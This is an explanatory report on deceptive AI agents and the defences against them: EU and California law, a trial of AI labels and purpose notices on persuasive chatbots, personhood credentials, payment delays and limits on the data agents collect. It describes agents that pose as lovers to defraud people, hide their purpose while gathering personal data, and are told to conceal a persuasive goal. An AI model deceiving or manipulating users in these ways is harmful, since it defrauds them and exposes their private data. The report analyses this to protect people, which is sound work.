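Article 5 of the Act addresses hidden purpose more directly. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. According to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to decide and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that lawful advertising does not in itself count. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to Inhumain's *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*.

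An agent that poses as a lover and persuades someone to empty a savings account would very probably meet these conditions. The data-gathering agents in the trial by Zhan and colleagues are a harder case. They deceived people about their purpose, but a regulator would have to show that disclosing an age, a job and a few hobbies was likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that nudges millions of users slightly towards one candidate is harder still, because no individual user has lost much. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

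A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. It does not list loneliness, which romance scammers look for, though a regulator might argue that loneliness is part of someone's social situation.

European data protection law may be easier to use against an agent that collects personal data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that this law already restricts manipulation based on personal data, through duties such as fairness. Italy, for example, fined the company behind Replika without having to prove that the app had manipulated anyone.

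### California's separate rules

California has several narrower laws. Its bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. The law doesn't cover an agent that only compiles files on people. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, anyone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the section, whatever goal they gave it.

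The legislature passed this law in 2018, when it was mainly worried about bots that distorted commerce and politics, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). AB 410, a bill meant to strengthen the law, has been held in committee since August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*. Users cannot sue under the bot law itself, but Perkins Coie (2019) notes that the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

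A second law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes these as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would think it was human. According to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees.

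In September 2026 the governor signed two more laws. One, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), fills the customer-service gap for businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses may not present a customer-service chatbot as a human. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment. The law does not cover a small online shop that gives its returns chatbot a human name and photograph.

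The other, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, protects users under 18 and goes much further. From July 2027, companion chatbots talking to a child may not claim to be human, simulate romantic interest, use excessive flattery, or ask for gifts or purchases as a condition of the relationship. Operators may not sell a child's personal information from the chats, and may use it only for the service, safety or legal purposes. The chatbot's long-term memory is off by default. Operators that do not check ages must give every user the main protections, so some adults will benefit too.

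| California law | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|
| Bot law | Attorney General | $2,500 per violation |
| Companion chatbots | Users harmed by a violation | No fixed maximum; at least $1,000 per violation, plus fees |
| Customer-service chatbots | Public prosecutors | $5,000 at first, then $10,000 per violation |
| Companion chatbots used by children | Public prosecutors, and children harmed or their parents | $5,000 per child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits |

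SB 1119 may create a six-month period in which operators owe children no more disclosure than adults. It deletes an operator's existing duty to tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI. The deletion would probably take effect on 1 January of the following year, as most California laws do, but the new duties towards children begin on 1 July. LegiScan's *CA SB300* lists another bill, in committee in July 2026, that would amend the same section, so operators should check the current wording.

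Adults still have less protection against reuse of what they disclose. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling sensitive personal information to third parties.

### What labels and purpose notices changed

Most of these disclosure rules require a label about the agent's identity. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared such a label with a notice that also revealed the agent's purpose. They recruited 1,500 British adults through Prolific in the last week of July 2026, with quotas for age, sex and party. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot followed the facts-and-evidence instruction described earlier, and the researchers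 chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds and a banner throughout the chat. The third saw the same badge and a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The warning stated which position the chatbot would argue for and how, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and disclosed that the chatbot would not admit its goal. The chatbot's server never received the participant's group, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure.

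| Disclosure | People | Average rise in support (points out of 100) | Correctly recalled the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 | – |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 | 97.8% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 | 79.1% |

After adjustment for first ratings, the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points (90 percent interval −2.0 to 2.1). The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect within 3.7 points either way would be too small to matter, and the whole interval falls within that range. This is better evidence that the label had little effect than a non-significant result alone would be. The purpose notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 percent interval 4.4 to 9.3).

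Every participant heard an argument, so the 12.6 points include any change from answering twice. If that change was two points, the notice cut the argument's effect from 10.6 to 4.3 points, or by about 60 percent. The differences between the groups do not depend on that assumption.

About a fifth of the people who saw the purpose notice did not recall it correctly. If the notice had no effect on them, its effect on the rest must have been larger than the average. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate this larger effect at 8.6 points. They divide the notice's average effect compared with the label alone, 6.66 points in this analysis, by the difference between the two groups in the share who reported seeing a purpose notice, 77.7 percentage points. A notice that more people take in might therefore protect better, though people can also be influenced by a warning they later forget.

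Participants who saw the notice looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. The notice reduces persuasion whether or not the arguments are sound, so it would also make an honest health campaign less persuasive.

The notice combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which one worked. A short line such as "this chatbot promotes a policy" might have much less effect than a card revealing that the chatbot was told to conceal its goal. Participants also had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas real users could leave as soon as they read the card. The effect might also wear off once people have seen many such cards.

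Even participants who saw no disclosure knew that the chatbot represented "a campaign promoting this policy". Users of a general assistant with a hidden political purpose have no such hint, so a notice stating its purpose would give them more new information. The notice would have to be true, however, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want notices to be binding and open to audit. They suggest the EU's political advertising rules as a model. Those rules require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to target people, but do not cover chatbots.

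### Labels on agents that pass as human

In this experiment, between 98 and 99 percent of participants in every group, including the one that saw no label, recognised that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30 percent of the unlabelled group also falsely remembered seeing a label. The results therefore do not show that AI labels are useless when an agent passes as human.

A label identifying a chatbot can only influence people who didn't already know they were talking to one. In the unlabelled group, about 2 percent thought their partner was human or were unsure. Even if a label had eliminated the 12.6-point shift among those people, the group's average shift would have fallen by about 0.25 points (0.02 × 12.6), far too little for the study to detect. If 70 percent had thought the chatbot was a person and a label had cut their shift by a third, the average would have fallen by about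 3 points, which the study would probably have detected.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two other experiments that changed what people believed about the source of a message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories were similarly persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. The second result is more relevant to an agent that passes as human, and it suggests that a label would do little against one that persuades with facts.

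Labels are likely to help most when an agent relies on affection and least when it relies on arguments. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. A label would also reveal the lie on which a romance scam depends, but the fraudsters who run these scams are the least likely to label their agents.

Researchers could test this with an agent that most people take for human, by labelling it as artificial for a randomly chosen group of users. They should first confirm that users who don't see the label do think the agent is human. They should also measure what people disclose and do as well as what they think, because a label might stop someone from sending a photograph without changing their opinions.

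### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A proof-of-personhood credential puts the burden of proof on humans instead of machines. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues described a version designed to protect privacy in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). It works roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already enrolled. It might inspect a passport, meet the applicant or scan a part of the body such as the iris.
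2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number and keeps it. The issuer adds a scrambled version of the number to its list of valid credentials.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation showing that the phone holds the secret behind one entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
4. The phone also combines the secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that site and a different one elsewhere.

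The site can therefore limit each person to one account without learning their name, and two sites cannot match their users by comparing pseudonyms. The proof shows only that someone with a valid credential approved the account, not that this person is honest, is the one in the profile picture, or wrote the messages.

A verified person can let a language model write everything, or sell or rent the credential to someone else. A credential is therefore weak evidence of who is typing, but requiring one can make large networks expensive. Meta found one network with more than 500,000 accounts and Pages. If each needed its own credential, rented at a hypothetical $10, the operator would spend more than $5 million. The requirement would do less to deter a romance scammer, who can work with a single account, or a compound with 300 trafficked workers, which can enrol each of them.

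The privacy risks arise mainly at enrolment. The issuer has to know who has enrolled to refuse second applications, and a stolen database of iris scans is worse than a stolen list of passwords because people can't change their irises. People without documents or a suitable phone may lose access to services that require a credential. Someone who criticises a government anonymously may not trust that government's promise that it cannot trace the credential, even if the mathematics is sound.

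Credentials also make a platform's mistakes more serious. Today, someone a detector wrongly bans can open another account. If credentials limit each person to one pseudonym on the site, a wrongful ban could be permanent. A platform that uses credentials therefore needs an appeals process. Before shutting out unverified accounts, it should try limiting how many strangers they can contact.

### Checking the person and delaying the payment

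A second channel is a way of reaching someone that did not come from the suspicious call or message. If a caller sounds like the listener's sister and asks for money, the listener can hang up and ring the sister's saved number. If a message claims to be from a bank, the customer can call the number printed on their card. These checks work however good the imitation is, because the fraudster would also have to control the second channel to pass them.

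Identity checks that rely on an independent phone number work less well against an invented person, because the target of a romance scam has no such number for the lover. A video call that the lover arranges is not independent either, since software can alter a face and a voice. Checking the request is more useful. If the lover recommends an investment firm, the target can look it up in a financial regulator's register, or describe the plan to a friend who has never spoken to the lover.

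Organisations can require a second employee to approve any large payment or change of bank details. If a fraudster has a one in ten chance of fooling each employee, and the two judge independently, both will be fooled about once in a hundred attempts. This advantage disappears if the second employee relies on the first's judgement, so the second should check with the supplier without using contact details from the original message.

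Delaying a payment gives people time to make these checks. A one-day delay should help most against urgent stories, such as an arrest or an accident, because victims often learn the story is false once they reach the relative. Romance baiting is slower, and a victim who has come to trust someone over six weeks can easily still trust them a day later. For such payments, a bank would do better to delay the payment and also ask the customer who recommended the investment and whether they have ever managed to withdraw money.

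Most of the payments a bank delays may be legitimate. If one in 20 is fraudulent, 19 honest customers wait for every fraud the bank might stop. That may be acceptable for a first large transfer to a new account, but not for every payment. Delaying legitimate payments is still far less harmful than refusing them.

### Limiting what an agent asks for and stores

A company can protect users from its own agent by deciding in advance what information the agent needs. A returns chatbot needs an order number and the reason for the return, but not the customer's employer or family situation. An instruction in the system prompt is a weak safeguard, because the model may not follow it and the operator can easily change it. Software outside the model can protect users better by saving only approved fields, removing other personal details before storage and deleting the transcript after a fixed period.

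An agent's memory of past conversations needs separate limits. California's rule for children, which turns long-term memory off by default, is a sensible starting point for adults too. A language-tutoring agent could still store the verbs a student gets wrong, but not personal details such as the student's divorce.

Marketplaces that let outsiders publish agents could impose similar limits on those agents. Zhan and colleagues created their malicious agents by changing only the system prompt, so the marketplace should read those prompts and also test each agent by posing as a user. If an agent advertised as a book recommender keeps asking about income, the reviewer has found a problem and doesn't need to prove what the operator intended.

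None of this stops an operator who runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Users of unknown agents can protect themselves only by disclosing less. Before giving a requested detail, they can ask whether the task would fail without it. A chatbot can plan a holiday, for example, without the traveller's full name or date of birth. Users should apply the same test to details they volunteer, because a model can infer a lot from them.

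### Testing whether a protection works

The evidence for training is weak, although it is popular with employers. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns and trained some of the employees who fell for them. On average, the trained employees' failure rate was less than two percentage points lower than that of the untrained employees. Most people spent very little time on the training page.

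That trial measured responses to emails, and there appears to be no comparable published trial of training people to resist an agent that befriends them for weeks. The purpose notice that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested had a much larger effect, perhaps because it appeared just before the conversation and described that particular chatbot. The two trials measured different outcomes, so the difference in effect is a reason to test specific, well-timed warnings but doesn't prove that they work better than courses.

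A test should measure the harm that the protection is meant to prevent. Counting the warnings a bank displays or the courses its staff complete does not measure that harm. Nor does counting the people who remember a label, since 97.8 percent recalled the AI label that changed nothing. To test a payment delay, the bank should count the money lost, minus refunds, and check whether victims sent it through another bank instead. To test personhood credentials, a platform could track the price of a usable fake account and the share of genuine users who fail to enrol.

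Random assignment matters because a bank that introduces a delay after a wave of fraud will probably see losses fall even if the delay has no effect. If withholding a promising protection seems wrong, the bank can introduce it in randomly chosen branches first, or compare two kinds of warning. Suppose 2 percent of suspicious payments end in a confirmed loss and a delay reduces this to 1.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the bank would need about 10,800 payments in each group, and more if it randomized whole branches.

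Limits on data are easier to test. A company can run test conversations in which invented customers mention facts the agent does not need, such as an illness or a salary, and then search its databases for those facts. If none turns up after 300 independent conversations, the company could still be storing them in up to about 1 percent of conversations, or 10,000 in every million. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the system prompt, because earlier results may no longer hold.
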